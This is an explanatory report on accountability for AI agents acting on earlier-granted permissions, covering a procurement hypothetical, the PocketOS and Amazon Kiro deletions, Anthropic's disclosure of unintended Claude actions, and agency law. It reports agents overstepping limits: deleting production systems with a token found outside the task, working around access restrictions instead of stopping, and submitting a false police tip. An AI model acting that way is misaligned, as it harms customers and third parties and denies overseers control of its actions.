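# AI agent permissions granted in advance and accountability for later decisions

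## How a permission granted in advance separates approval from decision

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An agent with access to a company's bank account can make a payment, for example, whereas a chatbot might only draft the payment request. The agent needs permission to act for its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Organisations usually give this permission early. A person approves a type of action, and the agent chooses the particular action on a later day, perhaps months later, without anyone reconsidering the permission.

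The delay between approval and decision matters for accountability, which is the duty of an identified person to explain an action and answer for it. Accountability rules mostly place this duty on the person who made the decision, but when an agent acts on a permission that someone approved earlier, no person has made the decision.

Suppose that in March the purchasing manager of a furniture maker lets a procurement agent approve and pay suppliers' invoices up to a fixed amount, provided that each invoice matches an order and a delivery. In July a supplier delivers hinges that snap, and the manager decides to pay that supplier nothing more until it replaces them. The manager argues this out by phone and does not think of the agent. In September the supplier sends another invoice. It matches an order and a delivery and is under the limit, so the agent pays it, although the manager would have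 refused.

### Grants, scopes and tokens

In March the manager made a grant, which means that a known person gave an agent permission at a known time. The scope of the grant is everything it covers, which here means the action (paying), the resources (one bank account and one list of suppliers), the amount and the matching conditions.

The payment service has no access to what the manager intended. It receives a token, a piece of data that it accepts as proof that the holder may act. OAuth is the industry standard for letting one program use a person's account on another service. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2020), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, defines an access token as "a string representing an authorization issued to the client". The client is the program requesting access, and each token stands for specific scopes and duration.

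A permission string can leave out much of what the manager meant. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one named person. The system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service then checks the credential correctly but cannot detect that the message is going to somebody else. The furniture maker's case is worse in one respect, because the condition "unless we are in a dispute with them" seemed too obvious to state in March and so never reached the policy.

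The manager's grant is also a standing permission, one that stays usable until someone withdraws it. Fortune (2026) gives an example from online shopping, where a person may have approved the authorisation weeks ago and the application can still present a valid token at the checkout today. The alternative is a just-in-time permission, which a system issues for one task when the agent needs it and ends soon after. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the process. When the agent proposes a tool call, the system issues the authority to act only after checking that the chain of delegation is valid, the operation falls within the scope, the details satisfy the policy and the timing is right.

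Just-in-time permission shortens the life of the token, but it need not bring a person back into the decision. If the check runs automatically against the rules that the manager wrote in March, the hinge invoice passes and is paid with a token issued seconds earlier, based on a judgement made six months before. Just-in-time permission helps with the September payment only if the check involves a person or new information about the supplier. Asking a person every time also has a drawback. Surapani and colleagues warn that excessive requests wear people out until they tick a broad "remember my approval" option, which is a standing permission again.

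### The record of the September payment

Suppose an auditor wants to know why the company made a payment. An ordinary accountability record shows who decided to pay, when they decided, what they knew, and what power they had to stop the payment.

| Entry | The grant in March | The payment in September |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The purchasing manager | Blank: no person did |
| When | The date of the grant | A time for the payment, but none for any person's decision |
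| Knowing what | The supplier list, the limit, the suppliers' conduct up to then | Blank: nobody considered this invoice in the light of the dispute |
| With what power to stop it | Complete: the manager could have declined to make the grant | Partial: the manager could have withdrawn the whole grant, but did not know that the invoice had come |

Copying the left-hand column into the right would be a mistake, because the left-hand column records a different decision. In March the manager decided to let an agent pay routine invoices. That decision was reasonable and may still be, but nobody ever considered whether to pay for these hinges.

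Writing the agent's name in the first row doesn't help much either. *No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study, treats accountability directed at an agent as incomplete in principle, because the agent cannot understand or take to heart any consequences. The study calls this one of several breaks between an outcome and its origin. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci makes the practical point that one can sanction only the person or institution behind an agent, so a record that identifies only the agent does not show whom to sanction.

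Many organisations could not fill in even the March column. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This is an industry survey and the true share may differ, but the furniture maker is probably doing better than most because it at least knows who made the grant.

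An access log would correctly show the September payment as allowed, but not whether it was wanted. People who work with agents seem to feel the difference. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The study advises keeping what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for. *Right-to-Act* (2026) includes a payment that is authorized but not fully justified among its examples of the problem, which closely matches the case of the hinges.

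### What changes between the grant and the action

In the hinge case, the supplier went from reliable to unreliable while the grant stayed the same. Less visible changes have the same effect. Zhou and Zhang point out that a valid credential does not show that an action is still authorised, because another agent may already have spent the whole amount, or an earlier attempt at the same purchase may have gone through.

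The agent can also change after the manager approves the permission. Say the software vendor replaces the underlying model in June, and in August the IT department gives the agent a tool for making urgent same-day transfers. A system the manager never assessed now uses the permission under the same name. Surapani and colleagues call part of this problem tool-set drift, in which an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email, files or payments. It can then do more, although nobody has deployed new code. They recommend fresh approval or re-scoping (changing what an existing grant covers, usually to narrow it) whenever someone adds a tool, and they include a change of model or prompt among the triggers for revocation (withdrawing a grant before it would otherwise end). The agent's existing tools can change as well. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins to forward data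 to an outside service while its name and accepted inputs stay the same.

If the manager leaves in August, the successor inherits the supplier files but quite possibly no list of grants. Bucci wants authorisation systems to check "subject agency state", her term for whether the person behind a grant can still authorise, redirect or revoke it when the agent acts. She is mainly concerned with illness and incapacity, and her five states run from normal to permanently incapacitated. A resignation should be easier to handle because the company knows the date, but a token the company issued to the agent can outlast the manager's employment, and nothing happens to it on the manager's last day unless somebody has connected the staff list to the list of grants.

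Bucci's paper accompanies a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops specifications for digital identity. In that draft, *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu make the general point that authority that was valid when delegated may no longer be valid when the system acts, because someone may have revoked it, conditions may have changed, or earlier actions may have altered its scope. They propose checking authority when the agent acts as well as when the authority is issued, and refusing the action if the check gives no clear result. They also want logs to record the authority on which the agent acted, the conditions under which it acted, and the point at which the decision to act occurred. The draft has no official standing yet. It is undated, its abstract is a placeholder, and the foundation's *Trusted AI Agents Working Group* (2026)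 meeting notes list a draft report by Bucci for discussion on 11 May 2026.

Bucci and Lu also explain why the delay did less harm before. Governance frameworks assumed that the delegate would be a human being who could interpret ambiguous instructions, ask for clarification or decline to act. A clerk with the same written instructions as the agent might well have heard about the hinges over lunch and put the invoice aside. Bucci and Lu write that automated systems do not replicate this judgement, but that is too strong for agents built on current language models, which can read a letter of complaint and ask what to do about it. Bucci's own wording is more careful, saying that a person who loses authority halfway through a task stops, while an agent operating "without escalation paths" carries on. The furniture maker's agent had no information about the hinges and nobody to send questions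 to. A check at the moment of payment would have caught a revoked grant or a spent budget, but it would have caught the dispute only if somebody had recorded it where the check could find it.

Surapani and colleagues call the wider pattern authority drift. It occurs when the permission in effect at the point of use has become broader, harder to attribute or less limited in time than the authority granted at the start of the task. They mostly mean drift within a single piece of work, as one agent passes instructions to another, so that a call that was valid as the first step may be invalid as the fiftieth. The term also fits a grant that stays in use for half a year. The furniture maker's agent can do more than it could in March because it now has the transfer tool, and the grant is harder to attribute to anyone who can speak for it now that the manager is gone. The grant has not become less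 limited in time, because the manager never set an end date.

### Accountability, liability and the view that nothing is missing

Liability is the legal duty to bear a loss, and it can fall on an organisation even if no person in it decided anything. In the hinge case, liability is straightforward. The furniture maker paid with its own money through its own agent, so it bears the loss unless it can recover the sum from the supplier. Establishing this does not answer the finance director, who wants a person to explain why the company paid.

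Many people would say that a company is plainly accountable for what its AI agent does, because it chose to use the agent, set the terms and takes the benefit. Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, takes this position without qualification. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplies it, and that a breach can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026 according to the privacy group EPIC, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously.

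*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) recounts an older philosophical argument by Matthias, who introduced the idea of a "responsibility gap". He argued that nobody can hold a human responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle. The hinge payment is a poor example of such a gap, because anyone who read the March rules could have predicted that the agent would pay, and purchasing managers know that suppliers sometimes send bad goods. The case against a gap is therefore stronger here than it is for Matthias's machines.

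*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes that case in detail. It argues that anyone in a role has a duty to guard against certain harms, as a driver must guard against collisions. A principal with an agent carries out this duty by setting the agent's terms beforehand, inspecting what it did and revising the terms. If harm then occurs within the role, the principal must answer for it, whether or not they were at fault. Answering means giving reasons, and blame follows only if the reasons are bad. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for an act only if they had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. The manager had that opportunity in March and on every working day since.

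Under this view, the furniture maker cannot shift responsibility to the software, and an outsider whom the agent harms can make a claim without first finding a human decision. Any responsibility the vendor has does not reduce the company's. Baum and colleagues hold that both can be fully answerable for the same harm.

The comparison with an employee is less reassuring than it looks, because an employee can be asked to explain a decision. When a clerk pays a disputed invoice, the employer bears the loss, but the clerk can also be called in to explain. If an agent made the payment, only the employer is left to answer for it, and the employer is an organisation. Baum and colleagues can hold an individual responsible because, in their running example, one research-group leader instructs, inspects and corrects her own secretarial agent. In a company, different people do those jobs, and one of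 them may since have left. Their account also gives the company a separate duty to appoint a competent overseer, so the company is responsible if the post is vacant, but that does not identify a person who can explain the payment. They also say that compensation is a separate question, which their framework does not settle.

California's statute leaves defendants free to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. For a standing permission, foreseeability depends heavily on the date on which it is judged, which the statute does not specify. Hardly anyone could have foreseen this payment in March, when the supplier was sound, but by August it was obvious to anyone who thought about it.

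Overseeing an agent also takes a person's attention. The Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses to have a person keep checking whether the agent decides correctly. If that person checks every invoice, the company loses most of the benefit it wanted from the agent, but checking only a sample may miss the decisions that matter most. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that the marginal cost of another automated action is very low, while accountability generally requires somebody to examine the particular case. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) similarly complain that regulators place responsibility on deployers, who struggle to oversee every agent and every decision.

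Outsiders are in the weakest position. If the agent had wrongly refused to pay a small supplier, the supplier would not have known about the permission granted in March. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artefacts it examined, but rarely found any notice to the people affected or any way for them to challenge the action. The company's liability is of limited use to a supplier who cannot find out that an agent refused the payment or who gave it permission.

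## Coding agents that deleted live systems: PocketOS and Amazon

In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's live database. Unlike the furniture maker's agent, which used its permission for the purpose the manager had in mind, this agent used a permission that the founder had created for managing web addresses. Car rental firms use PocketOS's software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a tool that writes and runs code for programmers, running on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, which rents out computing and storage.

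While his customers were still without their records, PocketOS founder Jer Crane blamed Cursor and Railway in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each had a business to defend, but their accounts agree on the steps that led to the deletion, so that part is fairly reliable. They disagree about the token and the backups.

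### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that its login details were not the ones the system expected. A programmer would normally stop and look for the right details or ask a colleague. The agent instead decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway.

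The agent needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove PocketOS's web domains from the command line. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, which lets programs send instructions to the service. The token was valid, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database, the live one with customers' bookings. Crane says it took nine seconds.

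Anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone. Abdelwahab explains that programmers' automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request. Such scripts run commands that a person wrote beforehand, whereas the agent composed its own command and had the same access.

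The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume and stated in its documentation that wiping the volume would delete them. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

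Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing that Railway had recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on the website. Crane's report that the backups were lost therefore matched what he could see but was wrong. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as website deletions, and now delays backup deletions too.

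### The date of the deletion and the age of the token

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, although reports disagree about the date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April, and Crane wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday". He also mentioned that Railway had advertised a new connection for AI agents on 23 April, the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives 24 April as well. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday.

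The token's age matters more here because it would show how much time passed between the permission and its use. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab gives it. Abdelwahab calls the token "long-lived", but that describes how long a token stays valid, not how long this one had existed. Crane could have created it two years earlier or the same week. Either way, it was a standing permission, because it still worked after the job it was made for and nobody had withdrawn it. But the PocketOS case is not evidence that permissions become dangerous after a particular number of months.

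### What Crane's token allowed

Crane writes that he did not know the token could delete storage, and that he would never have kept it in a file if he had. He says Railway gave no warning when he created it, and that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab disputes that every token had full access. Customers could create a token for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and could limit a project token to a single environment such as staging. Crane's token had the widest access. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

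A more careful choice of token might not have prevented the deletion, however. The three levels limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that connect through OAuth. Crane presumably wanted to manage the domains of his live service, and a token for the live project alone might still have been able to delete the live database.

A reader commenting on a Tom's Hardware report of the recovery asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete volumes. Crane never knowingly did. He made the token for his own use, and there is no sign that anyone at PocketOS decided to let Cursor have it. But the agent could read files on a computer where the token was stored and send commands from that computer. In practice, anyone who lets an agent read a folder also gives it every working token in that folder. PocketOS's record therefore contains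 less than the furniture maker's, which at least includes a person who decided in March to let an agent pay invoices.

The agent also had written rules, including one against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover a request to delete storage at Railway. Whoever wrote the rule was probably thinking of lost code. A sensible reader would have applied it to a database as well, as the agent itself did, but only after the deletion.

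That came in its reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and should have asked first. Crane calls this a confession. It is weaker evidence than a log of the agent's work at the time, because a language model wrote it after the event in answer to an accusing question, and such text can be a reasonable-sounding reconstruction. The guess about staging is plausible, though, and would explain a lot.

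### Amazon's cost-management service in December 2025

Railway and PocketOS agree that an agent chose to carry out the deletion. Amazon's incident happened four months earlier, and the company argues that AI did not cause it.

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the incident, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had let an agent change a system that customers use to examine their costs. The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon makes and sells. In mid-December 2025, Kiro determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole setup in which the system ran. The interruption that followed lasted 13 hours.

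Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but the engineers in this case did not ask for it. A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages within a few months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a reply that blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. An Amazon spokesperson also confirmed to Reuters that only this service was interrupted. According to Amazon, the cause was a misconfigured role, which is the set of permissions a user has in a system, and the same thing could happen with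 any developer tool or manual action. A fuller statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* places the incident in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

The Financial Times and Amazon largely agree on the scale of the event. The newspaper wrote that neither outage was nearly as severe as the one in October 2025, which took many companies' websites offline for 15 hours. Amazon called the December interruption "brief" but gave no alternative to the 13-hour figure. It also told the newspaper that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence", thereby acknowledging that they were involved. Amazon did not deny in any of its statements that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

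Amazon's position on the other outage is less clear. The company first told the Financial Times that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing service. In its published reply, it then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if something went wrong inside the company without reaching customers. Three employees said the second incident involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant, but too little is public to say who decided what.

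After December, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a "peer", or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a second agent can act as the reviewer, the added check does not require a person to consider the change.

### Who created, started, chose and could have stopped

| | PocketOS, April 2026 | Amazon, December 2025 |
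|---|---|---|
| Who created the permission | Crane, for managing web domains, on an unknown date | Whoever configured the engineer's role. Amazon gives neither a name nor a date |
| Who started the task | A Cursor user at PocketOS, possibly Crane, who asked for routine work in staging | AWS engineers, who let Kiro make changes |
| Who chose the deletion | The agent | Kiro, according to the Financial Times' sources. Amazon names nobody |
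| Who could have stopped it beforehand | Crane, by deleting the token or keeping it elsewhere. Railway, by delaying API deletions | Whoever configured the role, by narrowing it. The engineers, by asking for a second approval |
| Who could have stopped it at the time | In practice nobody, unless Cursor had asked the user first | An engineer watching Kiro's work, or a second reviewer |

No person appears in the third row for either company. The people in the other rows made decisions they could explain, but none of them considered whether to delete a live system. Crane could say why he kept the token in a file, and an AWS manager could find out who configured the role.

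The delay between permission and decision is less clear here than in the hinges case. Nobody has published when Crane's token or the AWS role was created, and the engineers may have set Kiro to work only minutes before the deletion. But both agents used access that somebody had set up earlier for other work.

### What "user error" explains

Much of Amazon's explanation is right. Kiro used only the permissions that came with the engineer's role, and an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand. A narrower role would probably have prevented the outage whatever tool the engineer was using. A role is also much easier to correct than a model's judgement, so it is the right place to start when trying to prevent a repeat. Amazon also keeps responsibility within the company by not using the software's behaviour to excuse everyone else.

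It is unclear which user Amazon meant. Amazon told The Stack that an engineer was working in a role with "broader permissions than expected". Whoever configured that role, perhaps long before December, made the error in the access controls, and this may not have been the engineer. If the engineer also expected narrower permissions, their mistake was to trust a role that a colleague had set up. Amazon uses the same phrase for both people, and neither of them needs to have decided to delete anything.

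According to Amazon, Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action". If Kiro proposed deleting the environment and the engineer agreed without thinking it through, "user error" would be the right description, and Amazon would know whom to ask about the decision. Amazon has not said that this happened, and the senior employee's account suggests otherwise. The employee said the engineers let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention". If that is correct, somebody had probably decided to let Kiro act without asking, either by changing the default or by approving its actions in bulk.

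The comparison with manual action is fair as an account of the cause, since an engineer who typed the same command would have caused the same outage. But Amazon could have asked that engineer why deleting the environment had seemed a good idea, and the answer might have exposed a misunderstanding that other engineers shared. After Kiro's deletion, Amazon can usefully ask why the role had such broad permissions and why nobody was watching, but it has only Kiro's logs and whatever explanation the tool generates to account for the choice itself.

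Companies introduce peer review because people make mistakes, so Amazon's new safeguards are only weak evidence against its claim of user error, though The Decoder suggests the two are in tension. The choice of peer review does suggest that the problem went beyond a misconfigured role, which Amazon could have fixed by reconfiguring it. Peer review has a second person check a change to a live system before it is made, and no one did that in December.

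The criticism made of the AWS engineer, that the user gave out too much access, could also be made of PocketOS. Crane created the token and left it where the agent could find it. His post barely mentions this and blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stored backups. But he did not know he was granting that much access, and Railway admits that its own design steered him towards the broadest token. Calling the incident user error would leave out Railway's share of the responsibility and would still not identify anyone who wanted the database deleted.

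### Anthropic's report on real websites

Crane could in principle have worked out beforehand that his token might be used to delete the database. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, an automated test chose the website at random, so nobody could have considered the particular situation in advance.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites and servers. The models exploited a simple software flaw, submitted sensitive forms and got around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic notified the US government agencies that owned some of the websites, and judged the real-world effects to be minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's term for most of this behaviour, "persistence", in which a model that cannot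 complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The PocketOS agent did much the same when its credentials failed.

The best-known incident began on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area at the time, but the website contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Like PocketOS's rule about git, the instructions covered only the dangers their writers had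 thought of.

The police website flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the officers who vet such information. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They found the tip in their own records only after Anthropic told them about it.

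Anthropic shut down the testing process that produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour.

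## How the law of agency ends a human agent's old authority

Instructions given to a person can fail to cover a situation that arises later, as the rules for the PocketOS and Anthropic agents did. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, a human agent is expected to notice when an old instruction no longer fits.

In the United States, the law of agency comes mostly from court decisions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets it out in numbered sections. The institute is a private association of judges, lawyers and professors, so these sections are not statutes, but American courts often follow them. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person or an organisation, so software does not qualify.

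### Selling land after an oil discovery

Suppose a landowner tells a human agent in January to sell a field for $200,000. In June, a survey finds oil under the field, and the local newspaper reports it. The owner is travelling and has sent no new instructions. Then a buyer offers the full $200,000.

In January the human agent had actual authority, meaning authority that the principal had really given. Under section 2.01, this authority depends on whether the agent reasonably believes, "at the time of taking action", that the principal wants the action taken. The January conversation is good evidence of what the owner wanted then, but an agent acting in June must hold that belief in June. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook reprints, a human agent must also interpret instructions in context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of. An agent who has read in the newspaper about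 oil on the land cannot reasonably believe that the owner still wants to sell it at the price of pasture.

Section 3.06 lists the ways actual authority can end, including death, revocation by the principal, and a change of circumstances. Under section 3.09, a change of circumstances ends authority when "the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". The authority to sell at $200,000 therefore lapsed in June, although the owner had not revoked it and perhaps had not heard about the oil.

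The word "should" makes the human agent responsible for connecting the article to the sale. An agent who read the article without thinking about the sale loses the authority, as does one who saw the point at once. Section 8.09 requires a human agent to stay within actual authority, and section 8.11 requires a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. In practice the agent has to call the owner before signing. An agent who doesn't can expect the owner to demand an explanation, and probably money. The furniture maker's record had blanks for September, but a record of this sale would have a name for June, because a person chose to sell and could have waited.

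The rule does not cover every change. A human agent who could not have heard about the oil still holds a reasonable belief and keeps the authority. The official comment on section 3.09 refers to circumstances that change in "drastic fashion", so a small rise in land prices would not be enough. Open Textbooks' *Implied Termination* (2016) gives the example of a human agent told to buy silver, whose authority may end or pause if the price doubles overnight. It is often sensible to treat the authority as paused, since the principal may still want the silver when asked.

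The age of an instruction can matter less than whether circumstances have changed. Chest of Books' *Agency Interests Of State As Affecting Continuance* quotes the Supreme Court's decision in Williams v. Paine, about a power of attorney that a Lieutenant Ransom and his wife gave in 1859 for the sale of vacant land in Washington. The sale took place in late 1864 or early 1865, when the Civil War was nearly over. The court held that war does not automatically revoke every agency and that the answer depends on the circumstances. The couple had wanted the money, the taxes were a burden, and the court saw no evidence of a relevant change. The authority they gave lasted about five years, through most of the war, while the authority to sell the oil field lapsed within five months.

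Older law relied more on fixed events to end an agent's authority. According to Chest of Books' *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, a woman's marriage could revoke a power of attorney she had given, and war between the principal's country and the agent's ended most dealings between them. Such rules were easy to apply because no one had to know what the principal wanted, but they could produce bad results. Deborah DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes one that automatically ended all authority when the principal lost mental capacity. People therefore could not appoint someone to manage their affairs during a later incapacitating illness until statutes in every US jurisdiction allowed it.

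### Buyers who have not heard that the authority ended

If the human agent signs the sale in June anyway, the contract may still bind the owner. The buyer can rely on apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and that belief is based on something the principal said or did. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends, until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

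Suppose the owner told the buyer in January that the agent was handling the sale. If the buyer has heard nothing about the oil, they can probably hold the owner to the contract. That would be harder if the buyer had read the same newspaper and hurried to sign at the old price, because they would also have had reason to doubt that the owner still wanted to sell.

Chest of Books' *Necessity Of Notice Of Termination Of Agent's Authority* describes a court case in which a land buyer, Mannia, paid the seller's agent, Liebner, after Liebner's authority to receive payment had ended. The seller, Mrs. Meeker, then tried to cancel the contract for non-payment. The court protected Mannia, who had received no notice of the change. Mrs. Meeker could have told Mannia that Liebner no longer acted for her, but Mannia had no way to check her private arrangements with Liebner.

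DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter, gives another reason for the rule. A principal who regrets a deal might falsely deny that the human agent had authority, and the outsider may be unable to prove otherwise. Apparent authority makes that denial less useful. An honest principal still has a remedy, because the landowner can pursue the human agent who ignored the newspaper.

The protection covers only reasonable beliefs. In a case that DeMott recounts, a man with a Recovery Express email address bought scrap railcars with a cheque for $115,757.36, which bounced. The seller sued the company, arguing that the address showed he acted for it. The court disagreed, since on that reasoning a night watchman with a company email account could sign the same contracts as the president.

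Software services often require less proof than that court did. Railway's system accepted Crane's token as enough proof to delete a live database. A Railway employee who received the same request by phone might well have wondered whether the customer meant it.

### Software as its owner's tool

Now suppose the landowner uses an AI agent that can negotiate and sign contracts electronically, and it accepts the buyer's offer in June. Section 1.04 limits principals and agents to "persons", a term that covers individuals, companies, governments and other bodies that can hold rights and owe obligations. A program can do neither, so DeMott classes it as an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, the user bears the consequences. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who goes off on their own business, but DeMott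 rules out that argument for a program.

Contract law reaches a similar result through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers electronic agents, which are programs that start or answer transactions without a person's review. As enacted in the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, the section allows these agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

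According to the Act's official commentary, the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. In one of its examples, a computer orders goods when stock reaches a preset level, and the order counts as the company's own. The furniture maker's payments follow the same pattern. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and they left courts free to adapt the definition.

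The June sale would therefore probably bind the landowner. The rules for electronic contracts supply the intention to sell, even though no one had a duty to stop and ask. The owner might have an ordinary contract defence, such as mistake or fraud, which the Act leaves in place. But the owner could not rely on section 3.09, because there was no agent in the legal sense to draw a conclusion from the newspaper.

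This result is good for the buyer, and it supports the view that responsibility for an AI agent is already clear. But the owner is worse off than with a human agent, because nobody had a duty to call about the oil, and the owner has nobody to question or sue for failing to call, except perhaps the software's supplier.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a 2026 review, reports that some scholars want agency law amended to recognise computer programs as agents. Section 3.09 could then apply to software. The landowner could argue that the program's authority had lapsed, and the buyer would have to prove apparent authority. If the buyer failed, a claim against the program would be worthless unless the law also gave the program assets or insurance. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* also criticises this literature for relying on common law and neglecting civil, religious and customary systems. Public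 officials' decisions raise separate questions, since some statutes treat a computer's output as the official's own decision.

### Kolt's agency problem and the "Delegation Rights" proposal

Agency law can still help with designing and regulating AI agents, even without applying to them directly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it this way, together with the economic theory of principal-agent problems. These problems arise when one party relies on another who has better information and may act against the first party's interests.

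A human agent must disclose what the agent knows or should know, but Kolt points out that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". The same uncertainty would make the lapse rule harder to apply to software. If an email about the broken hinges was in a mailbox that the furniture maker's agent could search but did not open, it would be hard to say whether the agent had notice of the dispute.

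Kolt also describes a human agent's authority as something the principal and agent keep working out. The principal gives an instruction, and the agent interprets it and sometimes has to come back with a question. AI agents will need to do something similar, because instructions are always incomplete. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying what it may sell or how.

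The usual ways of influencing human agents work less well on software. The human agent who sells the oil field risks a lawsuit and a damaged reputation. AI agents do not by default care about money or freedom, and Kolt adds that their failures often come from incompetence rather than disloyalty. Kolt cites section 3.09 in this context as one way an agency relationship can end, then considers how hard it may be to shut down an AI agent. Under section 3.09, the human agent is also supposed to stop without anyone having to shut them down, and this feature is more useful for a standing permission.

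Kolt would place liability on those who could have prevented the harm and have the resources to remedy it, which could include the developer as well as the user. This would also avoid rewarding companies for lax supervision. If liability depended on how closely a principal controlled an agent, companies could reduce their liability by supervising their software less, a point Kolt takes from the philosopher Matthew Oliver.

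Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, start from a different dispute, in which a user wants an AI agent to operate an online account and the platform objects. They define a delegation right as the account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use the holder's existing privileges. The proxy acts under the user's identity and cannot do more than the user could. The user can end the arrangement at any time. Zhang and Xu want the authorisation to be explicit, continuing and specific to a task, with logs of what the agent did.

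They prefer a certification system, in which a platform would have to admit agents that meet verifiable standards, including revocability and auditability, and could refuse the rest. They support this with a bargaining model of how much users, agent providers and platforms would invest under different rules, and describe their simulations as illustrative. The model mainly addresses whether the platform or the user should control access.

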